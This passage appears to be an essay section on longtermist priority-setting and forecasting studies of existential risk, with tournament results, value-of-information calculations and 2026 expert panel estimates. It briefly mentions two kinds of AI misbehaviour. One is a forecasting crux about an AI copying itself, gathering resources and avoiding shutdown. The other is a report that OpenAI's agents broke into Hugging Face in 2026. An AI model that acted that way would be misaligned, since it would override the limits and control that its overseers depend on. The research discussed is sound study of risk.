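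Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and shows what people should monitor, such as early signs that several systems are becoming fragile together. Many specialised bodies could watch different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, while a central authority oversaw the most advanced AI. But a regulator needs to know roughly where the danger level is, and Kasirzadeh leaves how to set thresholds for later work. The accumulative hypothesis is a good reason not to dismiss harms one at a time, but it can't yet support an estimate of the total risk.

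### What weighing needs besides size

Besides a factor's size, four things matter to anyone choosing what to work on: whether a change in the factor would help or harm (direction), how much people can change it (tractability), how little others already do about it (neglect) and how long the change would last (persistence). *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) discusses examples of each.

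It is unclear whether faster economic growth makes the long-run future better or worse. For instance, the values of whoever first develops AGI may matter a great deal. If those values tend to improve over time, faster growth could bring AGI before they have improved enough. It is clearer that better education and forecasting reduce existential risk, though nobody knows by how much. Uncertainty about whether a change helps or harms can greatly reduce its expected value. If a change has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is only a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help.

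How neglected a problem is affects how much another dollar achieves. In a model that Greaves and Tarsney discuss, each doubling of the money spent on a problem buys the same amount of progress. An extra dollar then achieves 100 times as much in a field that has received $10 million as in an equally difficult one that has received $1 billion. Long-term forecasting gets very little money compared with the enormous sums spent on education.

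Health systems are a promising case. More than half of all countries fall short of minimum international standards for detecting and controlling disease. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of bringing them all up to standard. Under most of the estimates of pandemic extinction risk they considered, doing so would save more lives per dollar, in expectation, than distributing bed nets against malaria. This comparison counts only the reduction in extinction risk, though better disease control would also benefit people alive today.

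Values and political institutions are less neglected, and improvements to them are less likely to persist. Huge numbers of people have tried to change them for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and Greaves and Tarsney see no clear mechanism that would make an improvement last. MacAskill would answer that AGI could provide such a mechanism, so this disagreement is partly about how soon lock-in will become possible.

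A small factor can easily come out ahead once someone considers all of this. Suppose war contributes 1.7 percentage points of existential risk this century, as Ord's figures imply, and some obscure factor contributes 0.1. A $10 million programme might remove a hundred-thousandth of war's contribution for a fifth of the century, or a thousandth of the obscure factor's contribution for half of it. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the work on the obscure factor prevents about 15 times as much risk. (Everything except the 1.7 is invented.)

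### A few factors or many

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of longtermism that differ greatly on how many factors matter. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct much more effort to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, and that effects on the far future determine the best option in nearly every decision anyone makes. It also holds that this would remain true for decades even if more than half of world GDP were spent on improving the far future.

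They think the usual arguments support only the minimal version. Most factors with a fairly robust case behind them affect technological risks, though often indirectly, as preventing a great-power war does. They find two plausible exceptions. One is patient philanthropy (investing money so that altruists can spend a larger sum later). The other is space settlement, because cosmic expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year.

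The main argument for a much longer list of factors is the "many levers" argument. Economic growth, population, education, tolerance and the relative power of countries each probably make some difference to the long-run future, and nearly every choice affects at least one of them. For instance, a nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive and so raise economic growth very slightly. If the future is vast enough, even that effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

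Greaves and Tarsney call the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows whether the stakes are large enough to make up for such weak effects. They also don't know whether faster growth is good for the long run, so they can't say whether the nutritious breakfast helps or harms it. The argument could therefore be sound and still be no help in choosing a breakfast, because a condition can matter to the future without anyone knowing how to improve it.

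How many factors are worth working on also depends on the budget. Greaves and Tarsney imagine that the world spends 0.001% of its GDP on reducing existential risk, with logarithmic returns to both that spending and ordinary consumption. If another dollar spent on existential risk now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best share of GDP to spend on existential risk is about 0.25%. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71%. Both ratios are within the range that longtermists seem to believe, which is wide because estimates of the future's size differ by many orders of magnitude.

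A few specialised projects might use up a small budget for improving the long-run future. With a much larger budget, those projects would soon run into diminishing returns, and Greaves and Tarsney think the best remaining investments would probably include good government, a working economy and an educated, prosperous public. Someone with little to spend should therefore look for a few neglected factors, while a government that took the long-run future seriously would have reason to work on many.

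## What forecasting studies show about optimists and pessimists

How much to spend on preventing existential catastrophe depends partly on how likely it is, and informed people's estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Since 2022, researchers have brought some of these people together, asked for their estimates and tried to find out what those estimates were based on. Most of the questions were about extinction or mass death, so the studies provide much less evidence about how good people expect a surviving civilisation to be.

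### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they estimated various dangers and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The organisers offered bonuses to people who argued persuasively and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

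According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. Their median estimates for extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. By those estimates, nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. People who agree about the total risk could therefore have different views about which danger to work on.

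People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. They may be gloomier than others, or they may believe that all three dangers share a risk factor, such as governments that cooperate badly. Researchers could test this by asking everyone for a second set of estimates, assuming that governments cooperate well. If the correlation mostly disappeared, the shared factor would explain it better than temperament.

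Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern could also arise if those people think AI becomes dangerous only after it passes a threshold. Someone who expects AI to take ten years to reach that threshold should make ordinary forecasts about the next two.

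Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting over a week for replies from teammates, most of them anonymous, and another had wanted video or voice calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore suggests that written exchanges between busy strangers don't resolve this disagreement, but it is weaker evidence that nothing could.

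### How the early forecasts turned out

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its forecasts about AI are now mostly of historical interest. But researchers can also use them to check whether optimists or pessimists were better at predicting the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the results of 38 of the 172 questions.

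The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

But the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also expected machines to capture about 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, and superforecasters expected about 32 times as much. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on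 climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But this was a weak test. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that nothing would change. Such a rule would be accurate until an unprecedented catastrophe happened.

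Questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts' picture of AI is the better one should rise ninefold. If he doesn't, the odds should move towards the superforecasters by only about 9%, because both groups expected this.

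### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the worried experts.

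The sceptics and the worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent dystopia didn't count. The median sceptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three had changed their minds about a security factor rather than accepted the sceptics' arguments.

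Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well. The groups also mostly agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about how soon AI would become far more capable than humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

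The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force that shapes the future, and the sceptics gave 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups agree more about the long run. However, they extended the period and widened the list of outcomes at the same time, so this comparison doesn't show how much each change narrowed the gap.

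A sceptic who expects AI to take over in 2450 has more reason to work on slow-moving factors than someone who expects it in 2045, because the later date leaves four centuries for better institutions, safety research or moral reflection. The sceptic isn't necessarily optimistic about humanity, though.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR (which tests AI systems) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

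Part of the reason is that the two groups were waiting for different evidence, so an answer that persuaded one would often not persuade the other. The questions most likely to change the worried group's views were mostly about research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

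In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023, though it didn't show that an AI could resist being shut down. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people the same questions again.

### How much an answer is worth

To compare questions like these, researchers use the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Let $U$ be the catastrophe and $C$ the event that the question is about. A simple version of the measure is

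$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,\big|P(U\mid C)-P(U)\big| + P(\neg C)\,\big|P(U\mid \neg C)-P(U)\big|,$$

where $\neg C$ means that the event doesn't happen. The vertical bars around each difference remove its sign. Without them the result would always be zero, because someone who already expected an answer to raise their forecast on balance should have raised it before hearing the answer.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and the question is whether the great powers will reach a working agreement on AI by 2030. This person thinks an agreement would occur in 5% of the histories that end in catastrophe and in 25% of the others. The overall chance of an agreement is then

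$$P(C) = 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.20.$$

Bayes' rule gives the chance of catastrophe after each answer:

$$P(U\mid C) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.25}{0.20} \approx 6.2\%, \qquad P(U\mid \neg C) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.25}{0.80} \approx 29.7\%.$$

An agreement would lower the forecast by almost 19 points, and the lack of one would raise it by almost five. The average change, weighted by probability, is 7.5 points. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would change the forecast by 37.5 points on average, so knowing whether there will be an agreement is worth a fifth as much.

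The percentage depends on the scale. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability $p$ is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The answer reduces entropy from 0.81 to 0.77 on average, and the oracle would reduce it to zero, so on this scale the question is worth only about 5% of the oracle. The agreement is invented, but its probabilities match an example that Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate their better questions. At least half of the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5% to 10% of an oracle.

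A question can be very informative without being about a cause. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Such a change would be evidence about the risk, because people whose judgement one trusts have probably learned something new, but persuading them wouldn't in itself make AI any safer. An agreement would be partly a sign of good government, as great-power peace would be, so the fall from 25% to 6.2% overstates the agreement's effect.

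The measure also gives low scores to powerful but unlikely events. If a treaty had a 1% chance of happening and would halve a 10% risk, the expected change would be only a tenth of a percentage point. A diplomat who might be able to bring about the treaty should still consider it, even though a forecaster could reasonably ignore it.

### Conditional trees

Good forecasting questions are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to get them from experts. The interviewer begins with the final question, in this case whether AI will help to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The expert names an event that would greatly change their answer and has at least a 10% chance of happening. They then imagine that the event has or hasn't happened and name the next event that would matter. The result is a tree of possible histories with a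 probability on each branch.

Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events in the questions were and how each answer would change their forecasts. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

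The highest-scoring question, at about 6.3% of an oracle's value, was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The next, at about 3.6%, was whether AI systems would disempower many people by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of its citizens from voting. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%. That score could be low because the forecasters thought such restrictions very unlikely, so it doesn't show that the restrictions would be useless.

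These rankings come from eight people who were fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts put more weight on whether researchers had aligned AI, but McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak because the samples were so small. The method seems more valuable than the rankings because it makes people state which events would change their minds, and they can later check whether those predictions were right.

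### The expert panel of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from a regular survey that the institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the main group as computer scientists, economists and technologists, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

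In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
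| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who thinks the two scenarios equally likely and accepts the figures for 2100 would put the overall risk at 6%. Learning which scenario is true would raise or lower that estimate by four percentage points. Measured by entropy, this is about 7% of the information they would get from an oracle that revealed the outcome, so the speed of progress is about as informative as the better questions in the adversarial collaboration.

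The experts' reasons support the view that speed matters partly because it affects other factors. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a huge one. Some of the difference between the columns may still have causes other than speed, since a world with very rapid progress might also be one where companies race harder or governments regulate less.

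The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause is 15%. The slow-progress figures imply a total of about 7%, because 2% is roughly 30% of that. The risk from everything except AI is then about five percentage points in both cases. If so, the experts don't expect rapid progress to do much about other dangers, contrary to Bostrom's hope that a safe superintelligence would help to control them. (Medians for different questions can come from different people, so this is only a rough inference.)

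The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of them, China and Russia, that way. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 25% chance that two of the other eight will become authoritarian too. This somewhat supports the worry that AI makes it easier to seize or keep power, though a country that becomes authoritarian may not stay so permanently.

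Superforecasters were now more pessimistic than experts on at least one question. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

Rapid AI progress could also bring large benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people can't currently eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Rapid progress can therefore make catastrophe more likely while improving life for those who survive. But health and life expectancy in this century are poor predictors of how a civilisation will treat digital minds or divide up space.

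Researchers can also condition forecasts on policy. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports on a study in which researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech collected anonymous contributions from experts over three rounds. A warning about what happens without action is useful, but measuring how much action would help also requires the same experts' estimate of the risk if people do act.

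### Tiny probabilities and unusual forecasters

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, since experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller and still change estimates by a factor of a thousand. The difference between estimates of 0.1% and 0.01% deserves little weight until someone runs the same test on experts.

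Nobody would be left to collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction. The tournament's organisers partly got around this by scoring people on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did best gave lower estimates of every risk. That is some evidence for the optimists, but someone whose own view is close to the average can do well just by assuming that others agree with them.

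Questions that ask forecasters to predict their own panel's later judgments cause similar problems. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers discuss an error in how the institute had presented one result. Panel members had predicted what share of the panel would later say that each scenario had come true, not the probability that it would. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

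The choice of participants also matters. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. For the adversarial collaboration, staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the movement suggested the worried experts. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show what a typical expert thinks.

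### How fast the world usually changes

These disagreements rest on different starting points. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. They also put more trust than the sceptics did in theoretical arguments with several steps.

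A small calculation suggests why such differences can produce an enormous gap. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in sequence. Someone who gives each step a one-in-three chance, given the earlier ones, gets an overall probability of $(1/3)^6$, or about 0.14%. Someone who gives each step a three-in-four chance gets about 18%. These results are close to the two groups' final medians, although neither person is very confident about any single step.

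If the sceptic learned something that raised the probability of one step to three in four, their total would rise only to about 0.3%. This may be another reason the best single question closed so little of the gap. But the steps probably aren't so separate. Evidence that the world can change very quickly might raise the probability of several at once, and so do far more to bring the two sides together.

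Comparing people's reasoning step by step may therefore be more useful than waiting for their final numbers to agree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes something like this, using forecasts of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" to make people's vague models of the world easier to inspect. For instance, two people could discover that they agree about the technology and disagree only about whether governments would respond in time.
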